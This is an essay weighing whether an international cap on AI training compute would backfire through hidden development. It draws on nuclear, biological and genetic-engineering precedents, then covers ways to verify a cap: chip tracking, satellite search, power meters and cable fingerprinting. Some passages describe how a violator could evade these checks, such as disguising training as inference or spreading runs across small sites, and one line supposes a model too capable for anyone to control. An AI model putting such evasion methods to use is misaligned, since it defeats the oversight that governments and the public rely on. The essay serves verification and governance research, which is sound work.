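Some accounts overstate the success of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Iraq had about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and might have been less than a year from a nuclear test. But this uranium was reactor fuel that inspectors already knew about, and Iraq's secret plants had not made it.

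After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to seize this fuel for a bomb. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq intended to begin after a routine inspection in November 1990 and have the metal ready by April 1991. Iraq's separate long-term programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Inspections had not revealed that programme, but Iraq still had not completed a weapon after about ten years of hidden work.

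There is some evidence that enforcement made Iraq more determined. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack turned a loosely organised effort into a serious secret programme. If she is right, the bombing caused this change, rather than Iraq's promise under the treaty.

Baute recalls that after inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, policymakers accepted vague intelligence and worst-case guesses about a revived nuclear programme. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites without finding evidence of such a programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its own search found no revived programme either. A government enforcing a ban can therefore badly overestimate covert activity as well as miss it.

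### Iran's undeclared enrichment sites

Iran had also joined the NPT and accepted inspections. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz, partly underground. Such plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel or, after further enrichment, for bombs. The IAEA later reported that Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and had hidden some of its nuclear material and experiments.

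In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed Iran's second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply an ordinary power station but potentially enough to make material for a bomb.

Part of the dispute was about whether Iran had legally avoided the rules or broken them. Iran argued that it did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, which was the rule when work on Natanz began. Iran accepted a stricter rule in 2003 and tried to withdraw from it in 2007, but the IAEA did not recognise the withdrawal. The argument was therefore much weaker for Fordow, and it did not apply to the earlier undeclared experiments.

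Inspectors still lacked important records years later. In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took 55,000 pages and 183 discs from Iran's secret nuclear archive (FDD, 2019). FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, favours a hard line on Iran, but it reports that American and British intelligence officials considered the files genuine. The files documented weapons work that, according to an American intelligence assessment, Iran had halted in 2003.

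Iran suffered years of sanctions over its nuclear work, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation responded to another American attack in February 2026. Robison found that other countries also faced a higher risk of attack as they came closer to a nuclear weapon.

Iran made most of its later progress towards a bomb openly. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the level for ordinary power stations, at sites the IAEA knew about. Discovering a secret plant does not stop a state that is willing to continue openly.

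### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty fail?

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, published by the conservative American news site Free Beacon, uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as evidence against an AI treaty. It points out that the world had five recognised nuclear powers when the NPT was ratified and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since. It gives American military protection most of the credit for stopping others.

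The count is slightly wrong, because Israel built its first bomb in 1967, before the treaty took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa built theirs later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its six weapons. North Korea is the only country that joined, cheated and went on to test a weapon. It announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

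Many people had expected far more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. After India's first test in 1974, the Central Intelligence Agency thought ten more countries had the potential and motive to build a bomb, according to an article republished by Bunk, a history website. These warnings were about what could happen, so they do not show how many countries would have built weapons without a treaty.

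The evidence is better that many countries considered building nuclear weapons and stopped. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) identified 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme. Summaries of the study differ on whether 16 or 17 of them launched one, and ten acquired weapons. Some gave up before the NPT existed, so the treaty cannot explain every reversal.

The NPT's effect is hard to separate from the wishes of the countries that joined it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that a country might join because it never wanted a bomb, or because its allies pressed it to give up a bomb it did want. A new government might also inherit a treaty it would not have signed. A list of members doesn't distinguish between these cases. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members and seven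 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. If those chances stayed constant, about half of non-members would pursue a weapon within ten years, compared with 11% of members. But the method cannot fully account for secret intentions, and historians often do not know exactly when a secret programme began.

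The effect of American protection is also hard to separate from that of the treaty, because the United States used both together. South Korea, for example, began a weapons programme in the early 1970s and ratified the NPT in 1975, after the United States pressed it to stop. The treaty gave the United States a standard and inspections to help enforce it, while South Korea's need for American troops made the pressure effective.

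Alliance protection alone does not explain which countries built nuclear weapons. Britain and France tested them as NATO members, while Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons research without a formal American alliance. CSIS adds that Argentina, Brazil, China and France joined the NPT after the Cold War, when superpower pressure could no longer be the whole explanation.

Five members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are known to have cheated: Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria and North Korea. Little evidence suggests that the ban made them want weapons. They had rivals, and some had recently been at war. The treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear powers, although nobody can say by how much.

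### A research pause and a secret experiment

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could create bacteria carrying toxin genes, DNA from tumour-causing viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. The pause was voluntary, and there is no known breach. It ended in February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules.

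Scientists had good reason to comply. The pause lasted only about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment, and leading researchers had called for it. Few laboratories could do the work, and journals were unlikely to welcome a paper on experiments that broke the pause.

A breach did come to light once commercial competition grew. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA before the government certified it as safe. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, which delayed them only briefly.

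He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, edited human embryos to make the resulting children resistant to HIV, although Chinese guidelines prohibited starting a pregnancy with edited embryos. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. He had recruited couples and forged an ethics approval, but needed only a small team to do the work.

He Jiankui's project stayed secret for less than two years. In November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a public registry, and He Jiankui announced the births in online videos. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy but had not reported him publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

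He wanted recognition, which he could not get without revealing what he had done. His case is therefore weak evidence of how long someone could hide research whose results were useful even if kept secret. No wave of known copycats followed, so prohibited embryo editing appears to have stayed very rare, although the technology was widely available.

### Programmes that nobody found

Historians can study only the secret programmes they know about. In the best-known cases, something other than routine inspection exposed the work.

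| Hidden activity | Approximate time hidden | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale of Soviet biological weapons work after 1972 | 17 years | A defector |
| Iraq's nuclear weapons programme | 10 years | War and unrestricted inspections |
| Iran's centrifuge programme | 17 years | An opposition group |
| He's embryo experiments | Under 2 years | A journalist |

Inspectors have also had successes, such as in 1992, when their samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. But the table omits programmes that nobody has discovered, which may have been smaller, better hidden or luckier than those it lists.

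Known cases can also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten countries start secret programmes at the same time, and each has a 10% chance of discovery every year. After five years, outsiders would have found about four. Those four would have stayed hidden for less than three years on average, but the average for all ten, once all were found, would be about ten years.

Other governments suspected South Africa of building nuclear weapons, but it did not confirm this until 1993, after it had dismantled them. If it had kept quiet, the historical record might contain little more than those suspicions.

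The recombinant DNA pause may have had a similar gap. Western scientists did not know that the Soviet Union had a secret programme to engineer disease-causing microbes. According to Zilinskas, one of its later aims was to make plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which is close to the kind of work Berg's group wanted to postpone. There is no evidence that Soviet scientists did such experiments during those seven months, but outsiders had no way to check.

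A list of known breaches omits both violators who were never caught and would-be violators who were deterred. As CSIS points out, nobody can observe a weapons programme that a government decided not to start because it feared inspectors.

### Where AI differs from weapons

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the stage that is hardest to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves detectable emissions or needs large facilities, whereas a state can assemble the finished weapon in a small laboratory. Training a frontier model is more like enrichment because it takes thousands of chips. A small team may be able to improve algorithms or modify an existing model with far fewer chips, which makes that work more like assembly.

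Physical evidence of a violation would be weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. A particle of highly enriched uranium can show inspectors what a factory has made, but a chip looks the same whether it has trained a prohibited model or answered customers' questions. Inspectors would need records of the chip's work or some other way to check what it was used for.

A breach of an AI cap would also be harder to undo than a breach of a weapons ban. Inspectors disarmed Iraq by removing its uranium and destroying its equipment. If inspectors closed an illegal data centre after training had finished, the developer could still have a copy of the model elsewhere and run it on fewer chips than training required.

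Biology is a closer comparison to AI in that its equipment also has civilian uses. The Soviet Union worked on weapons, vaccines and other defences in many of the same institutes, so the existence of a laboratory was weak evidence of a weapons programme. Inspectors would have the same problem with AI data centres if a treaty limited research but allowed the centres to serve customers.

But civilian work can also make cheating riskier. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that a nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to attract attention and sanctions more damaging. A country with power stations has inspectors on its territory and depends on foreign fuel and equipment. An AI company that relied on foreign chips and customers would be in a similar position if it were also inspected.

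The largest difference between AI and these earlier cases may be commercial. Nobody could make an ordinary profit from anthrax bombs, and governments paid for nuclear weapons from military budgets. Advanced AI can earn money, so companies as well as states would want to exceed a cap. A company could also profit from using a prohibited model in-house without the publicity that He Jiankui wanted for his work.

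Inspectors would also have to keep up with a commercial industry. Allison and Herzog argue that technology useful for secret nuclear work improves steadily because companies develop it for other customers, while governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis. The IAEA discovered Iraq's programme in 1991 and did not adopt its stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, until 1997. Each country then had to accept it separately.

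## How well hidden AI computing can be detected

The third premise of the backfire argument is that hidden activity would be large and hard to detect. In AI, larger projects are harder to hide because using more chips leaves more evidence. A cap is therefore easiest to enforce if only very large projects can break it.

### What a large project needs

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need and that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with access to these companies' records could learn how many chips exist and who first bought them.

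The chips also need electricity and cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and must remove the same amount of heat. It can fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 can use chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

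The table shows how long a site of each of these sizes would need for a prohibited training run, assuming every H100-equivalent does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits runs of 10^24 FLOP, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set the limit at 10^27 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
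|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing unusual | 8 months | Over 600 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Similar to a hospital's | 3 weeks | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusual for the building's size | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large | 6 hours | 8 months |

A developer could break the stricter cap with hardware that fits in a container, but would need an enormous site to break the looser one within a year. However, a run of 10^24 FLOP would use only a quarter of the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1, a model already in use, so the breaches that are hardest to find would at first produce fairly weak models.

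A large project also leaves traces in its spending and staffing. At about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $310 million, not including the building or electricity. Skilled researchers would have to leave their previous jobs or hide their work on the project, and some proposals call for authorities to monitor where such people work.

### Searching for buildings

Satellites can search for suspicious sites without the host country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres and found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They therefore consider sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more mostly detectable, though they acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis.

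It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be hard to conceal.

Electricity records can also help find hidden data centres, because a data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, unlike most offices. Some factories and bitcoin mines do too, so the pattern can only suggest where to look. Searching for smaller sites also adds many more candidates. Roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 lawful sites, inspectors would have to visit 200 of them, perhaps to find a single violator.

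FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several. The images provide an independent check on permits and company announcements, which can be incomplete.

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Several data centres can work together on one model, so finding one may not reveal the size of the project. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain, which gives authorities a place to start counting them.

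Under one proposal, countries would first declare their chips, and inspectors would visit data centres to count them. Security cameras would then help confirm that no chips were removed. Authorities would add new chips to the inventory at the factory and track them to their destination. All this could begin with existing technology if countries let inspectors in.

A more technical method would let chips report their own locations. A chip would exchange messages with servers around the world. A very quick reply to one server would show that the chip was near that server, since no signal can travel faster than light. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before this method could be used.

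Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping new chips under control, finding existing chips that nobody declared, and making sure monitored chips do only permitted work. If a treaty kept new chips under control, inspectors would only need to find undeclared chips made before it took effect. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few factories involved. Factories for frontier chips are too large and complex to keep secret today.

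This system would be much tighter than current export controls, but a country acting alone could track chips only on its own territory or where other governments cooperated.

### How many chips outsiders can trace

Epoch AI's public data cover about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

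Epoch traced only 15% of the chips, about three million, to particular facilities. Its researchers were documenting the largest data centres, using permits, company documents and satellite images, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes their warning that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. At the power use in the table above, one site just under that size could hold almost 100,000 H100-equivalents.

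A government could learn much more about chips on its own territory. It could order Nvidia to hand over sales records, compare them with customs declarations and electricity bills, and get a warrant to search a building. Intelligence agencies can also look for sites abroad, although outsiders do not know how good they are at it.

Most of the companies in Epoch's data had no reason to hide their chips, so those chips were easier to trace than a violator's would be. Knowing who owns a data centre also doesn't show who is using it, because developers often rent compute and sometimes keep the arrangement secret. The public figures therefore don't show what share of a secret programme governments would find.

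Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster would probably be much smaller, because those chips are unlikely to belong to one owner.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips under a joint agreement called Plan A, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by an occasional contributor to the group's work. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This range is an 80% interval, and the group says its members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

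Even these low percentages could amount to a lot of computing power. If the world had 100 million H100-equivalents when an agreement began, 1% would be a million. The estimates also assume competent enforcement. Under the existing controls, smugglers have taken about 3% of the world's AI compute to China, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

### Checking what known chips are doing

After locating a chip, inspectors still need to find out whether its owner is breaking the cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

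| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Each chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors outside chips | Power meters help show how much computing took place, while auditors repeat some of the declared work | Auditors need a computing centre that both sides trust |
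| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Countries could start using the last three layers fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Their study is a working paper without formal peer review, and experts disagree about how hard the remaining problems are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for developing hardware that would work between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

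*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more optimistic. It concludes that, with serious effort, countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

Auditors can work out how large a hidden training run could have been by checking what a data centre's chips were used for. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s runs for 30 days, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours. If auditors verify 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 are enough for about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the owner could not have completed a run of 10^24 FLOP. If the same share went unexplained the next month, the combined total would be enough for such a run. To rule it out, auditors would have to verify a larger share or show that the owner had not split one training run across both months.

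Recent work suggests that power meters could reduce the unexplained share. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips can detect training that an operator has declared as inference. The best disguise was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more compute to get the same result. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that power readings set a fairly loose upper limit on hidden computing in the worst case, and that further checks can tighten it.

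Even a perfect test for detecting training would not be enough to enforce the AI Futures Project's cap on research compute. AI agents that write code and plan experiments run inference, as does a chatbot that answers customers. To tell these uses apart, auditors would need to know who requested the work and what happened to the results.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that could help detect hidden AI computing. They would sit on every data cable entering or leaving a cluster and calculate a short digital fingerprint of everything that passed. An auditor could later ask for the original data at a secure facility and check that it matched the fingerprint. The company would not have to reveal all its data, but if it altered the data the auditor requested, the fingerprint would no longer match.

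Secret research on a company's own declared chips would be easier to investigate than a secret site in another country, because it would take place at a known address and the authorities could question the employees there.

### How the chance of detection adds up

A modest chance of detection each year can become a large one if a project has to stay hidden for long. Suppose authorities have a 25% chance of finding a project in any year, independent of other years. The chance of missing it for three years is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, so the chance of finding it in that time is 58%. Over five years, the chance of finding it rises to 76%.

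Using several different methods raises the chance of detection in the same way. Six independent methods, each with a 20% chance of success in a year, would together have a 74% chance. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that this favours the inspectors, because a violator has to escape every method every time to stay hidden.

The yearly chances may not be independent, though. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, with a 50% chance of discovery each year, and the other half are impossible to find. In the first year the average chance is still 25%. But after three years authorities would have found only 44% of the projects, and they would never find more than half. The remaining projects are mostly the well-hidden ones, so the average chance of discovery falls each year.

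Several methods can also fail for the same reason. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", but network taps and power meters would both miss chips that a state kept out of the first inventory, because inspectors can attach them only to declared chips.

Employees' decisions to report a secret project are also linked, because a police state can frighten all of them at once. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet outsiders took about 17 years to learn its full scale. If the chance of detection were 25% each year, independent of other years, a programme would have less than a 1% chance of staying hidden that long.

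Links between detection methods can help inspectors too. A defector may name a site, which tells satellite analysts where to look, and an inspection there may turn up invoices that lead to other sites. Whether the methods reinforce one another or fail together depends largely on how much control the violator has over its territory and staff.

A project may also finish before detection becomes likely. In the table above, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents reaches 10^27 FLOP in about eight months. If the chance of detection is 25% a year, authorities would have about a 17% chance of finding the site in that time.

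### Better algorithms and smaller sites

All these methods become less useful as developers learn to do more with less compute, because governments then have to keep lowering the cap and finding smaller sites.

Estimates vary of how fast the compute needed for a given AI result is falling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier study that found a factor of 2.83 each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, a figure that includes improvements made after the main training run. It urges caution because one important input relies on only two families of models. Amodei estimates that the cost falls about fourfold a year.

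Estimates from other methods vary much more than these figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites could probably find if nobody was hiding it. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 2.83 a year, a site with 100 H100-equivalents could train one in the same time after about 4.4 years. With a factor of 3.5 this would take 3.7 years, and with a factor of four, 3.3 years. If the first such model needed a million H100-equivalents, governments would have about twice as long before a site with 100 was enough.

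Algorithms might improve more slowly for a small hidden project than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that save more compute in larger training runs, and less from a steady stream of new methods. Developers' compute budgets have grown about fourfold a year, so part of what looks like steady improvement in algorithms may come from using the same algorithms in larger runs. If this is right, a cap that kept everyone's training runs small would also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the cap.

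Governments could also restrict research on algorithms, as the draft treaty would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including a group aimed at covert projects. But algorithms are much easier to copy than chips, so a discovery in one laboratory could help a secret project elsewhere.

Better hardware creates a similar problem, because newer chips can provide the same compute in less space. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that training spread over many small sites weakens limits based on cluster size. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, has tightened the treaty's definition of a cluster in response.

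*Introducing Plan A* accepts that verification has a time limit. It argues that once an ordinary university's hardware can train a dangerous model, rivals will no longer be able to make an agreement that works without trust. It expects this to happen within a few decades. That is later than the rates above suggest, partly because Plan A would also hold back research on algorithms.

Tracking chips from the factory should be more reliable than searching for buildings, because inspectors can follow each chip whatever the size of the site it goes to. Chips already hidden when the agreement began are harder to deal with, and they would become more useful every year as algorithms improved, even if their owner never obtained more. A lower cap would also bring many more lawful businesses under inspection, which would cost more and intrude further on their privacy.

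## Whether hidden activity outweighs the visible reduction

If a cap halves the activity a regulator can observe, it will look successful in official figures even if the missing half continues in secret. Visible risk is the danger from activity the regulator can observe. A cap backfires only if it raises total risk, which also includes the danger from activity that is hidden or has moved out of the regulator's reach.

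### The break-even point

Suppose AI developers carry out 100 units of visible activity, and each unit adds one unit of risk. A cap cuts visible activity to 40 units. In response, developers carry out h units of hidden activity, each m times as risky as a visible unit. Total risk is now 40 + m × h, which exceeds the original 100 only if m × h is greater than 60.

| Hidden activity (h) | The cap backfires if each hidden unit is more dangerous than an ordinary one by a factor (m) above |
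|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 15 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 |

A tonne of illegal CFC-11 does the same damage as a legal tonne, and illegal production in the 2010s was too small to outweigh the visible reduction. Prohibition probably made illegal alcohol more harmful per unit than legal alcohol had been, because it moved drinkers from beer to spirits. Nobody has measured how the harm per unit of hidden AI activity compares with that of visible activity.

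The evidence on h is slightly better. According to Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling increased China's stock of AI compute by about half. If hidden activity were also half as large as the remaining lawful activity, h would be 20, and m would have to exceed 3. The AI Futures Project thinks China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute under a well-enforced agreement. m would have to exceed 600 if h were 0.1, or 43 if h were 1.4.

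As with displacement, only the hidden activity that the cap causes counts against it. If 5 of 15 hidden units would have existed anyway, perhaps in a secret military programme, the other 10 would each have to be more than six times as dangerous as ordinary work to outweigh the visible reduction.

A cap can also change how dangerous lawful work is. Suppose total risk is 100 without a cap, and a cap reduces visible risk to 40 if lawful work stays equally dangerous. If developers used the extra time to make each lawful unit a fifth safer, visible risk would fall to 32, and hidden risk would have to exceed 68 for the cap to backfire. If the cap disrupted safety research and made each lawful unit a quarter more dangerous, visible risk would be 50, and the cap would backfire if 15 hidden units were each more than about 3.3 times as dangerous as a unit without the cap.

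### If the largest project matters most

Adding up the units treats fifteen small projects as equal to one large one. This works for a harm such as AI-assisted fraud, where every user does some damage. It works less well if the main danger is a model too capable for anyone to control, because only the largest projects could build one.

Suppose the original 100 units were split equally among five companies, and the cap cuts each company from 20 units to 8. If risk depends only on the most dangerous project, the risk before the cap was 20. Fifteen hidden projects of one unit each would raise the risk above that level only if they were more than 20 times as dangerous per unit as lawful work. A single hidden project of 15 units would do so if it were just over a third more dangerous per unit. A secret state laboratory could therefore make the cap increase risk, even though the same number of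 chips scattered across a black market may hardly matter.

The risk probably lies between the two measures. If two projects each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19% when their failures are independent, but only 10% when both would fail for the same reasons.

A hidden project can also catch up with lawful ones that have paused. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, a rogue developer with 10% of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. The estimate has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, so the first figure could range from 17 months to almost four years. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic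 but writes here in a personal capacity, expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause leaves less compute for experiments, though automated research could have the opposite effect.

A cap that misses a large hidden project may lower risk for a few years, but no longer than that. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending system for at least a few years. He considers those years the most valuable for safety research, but warns that secret work on algorithms could defeat a decades-long pause.

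Amodei also distinguishes between hidden projects by how much harm they could do. He says an agreement with China needs "ironclad verifiability" unless it is "limited enough that defection would not be militarily existential" (NPR, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*).

### Why secrecy could make the work more dangerous

Companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of a 2023 debate. Nora Belrose, who argued in that debate that a pause would backfire, expected illegal laboratories to care less about safety than legal ones. Both points suggest that m is high.

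However, losing careful developers cannot by itself raise total risk, because the careless ones were already there. Suppose 80 of the original 100 units are careful work with a risk of 0.5 each, and the other 20 are careless work with a risk of 3 each, so total risk is still 100. Under a cap, 40 careful units remain and 15 careless units continue in secret. Total risk falls to 65, even though the hidden work is six times as dangerous per unit as the lawful work. The cap would raise total risk only if secrecy increased the risk of the careless work from 3 to more than 5.3 per unit.

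Secrecy might well make hidden AI development more dangerous. A hidden laboratory has no customers to report faults and no outside experts to test its models, and it cannot ask for help after an accident without exposing itself. The Soviet government lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and an illegal developer would have strong reason to hide an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

Belrose also argued that a pause would harm safety research by denying researchers advanced models to experiment on. She thought that theoretical work done before such models existed had left the field with misleading ideas. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that some of that early work had been right. Belrose's objection concerns the risk from lawful work, so it would apply even if nobody broke the cap.

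PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, responds in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that authorities could approve some training runs so that researchers could study larger systems. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that companies could share models with safety researchers without releasing them widely. Either approach would preserve some access for researchers, though Belrose expects government approval to slow safety research substantially.

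### Why hidden projects may stay small

Secrecy also makes a project less productive. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon after about ten years of hidden work. An illegal AI laboratory would have to recruit skilled people from a field that might be shrinking, and do so without advertising. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* argues that even a temporary ban dispels the excitement around a new technology, as investors quickly move their money elsewhere and students choose other careers.

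A hidden project cannot sell its models openly either. AI companies use revenue to buy chips, learn from how customers use their products, and attract investors and researchers by releasing impressive models. A hidden project would lose most of these advantages, although it could still use its own models to speed up its research.

PauseAI expects the loss of commercial rewards to reduce underground development, and thinks non-state groups would need at least a decade longer than the big technology companies to secretly gather enough resources to train human-level AI. If better algorithms halve the compute required every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years. If the companies needed a million H100-equivalents, a group would need about 30 a decade later, and many groups could hide more than that. If algorithms improved at half that speed, a group would need about 5,500,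 costing roughly $170 million, and PauseAI's prediction would be much more plausible.

A 2026 post, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, reports a conversation with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. The post challenges the idea that secrecy removes the rewards of AI. It argues that AI is useful even in secret, whereas a government gets much of the benefit of a weapon of mass destruction by letting others know it has one.

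According to antra, the leading companies' dominance now discourages others from looking for better methods, because everyone expects those companies to find them first. A cap would remove that discouragement, and the large stock of untracked chips would scatter into grey and black markets. Antra doubts that any limit on training could last more than three or four years.

These claims come from an informal online chat, and no figures support them. AI is useful even when used in secret, which is a good reason to expect a higher h than for weapons. Scattered chips would be harder to find but less useful for large projects. Antra's three or four years are close to Carlsmith's "at least a few years", so the two disagree less about how long a limit would last than about whether those years are worth the trouble.

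Antra also argues that a single real weakness would make a pause infeasible. But the 15 hidden units in the example are a weakness, and the cap still lowers total risk unless the hidden work is more than four times as dangerous as ordinary work. David Manheim similarly argued to Belrose in 2023 that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. The 2026 post reports earlier support for a pause and greater wariness after the conversation, but still favours a slowdown planned in advance.

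Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could deter a lot of dangerous AI research within its own country by seriously enforcing a ban, as governments do with research on chemical and biological weapons, although he thinks the temptation to break the ban would be stronger with AI. Stopping nearly all secret work on algorithms would take surveillance that he calls "extremely scary".

Matthew Barnett, another opponent of a long pause in the 2023 debate, argued that such a pause would either collapse or need increasingly harsh international pressure. Alexander considers a world dictatorship an unlikely result, because treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. If Barnett is right, trying to reduce h to zero could add more risk than it removes.

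### When a rival keeps going

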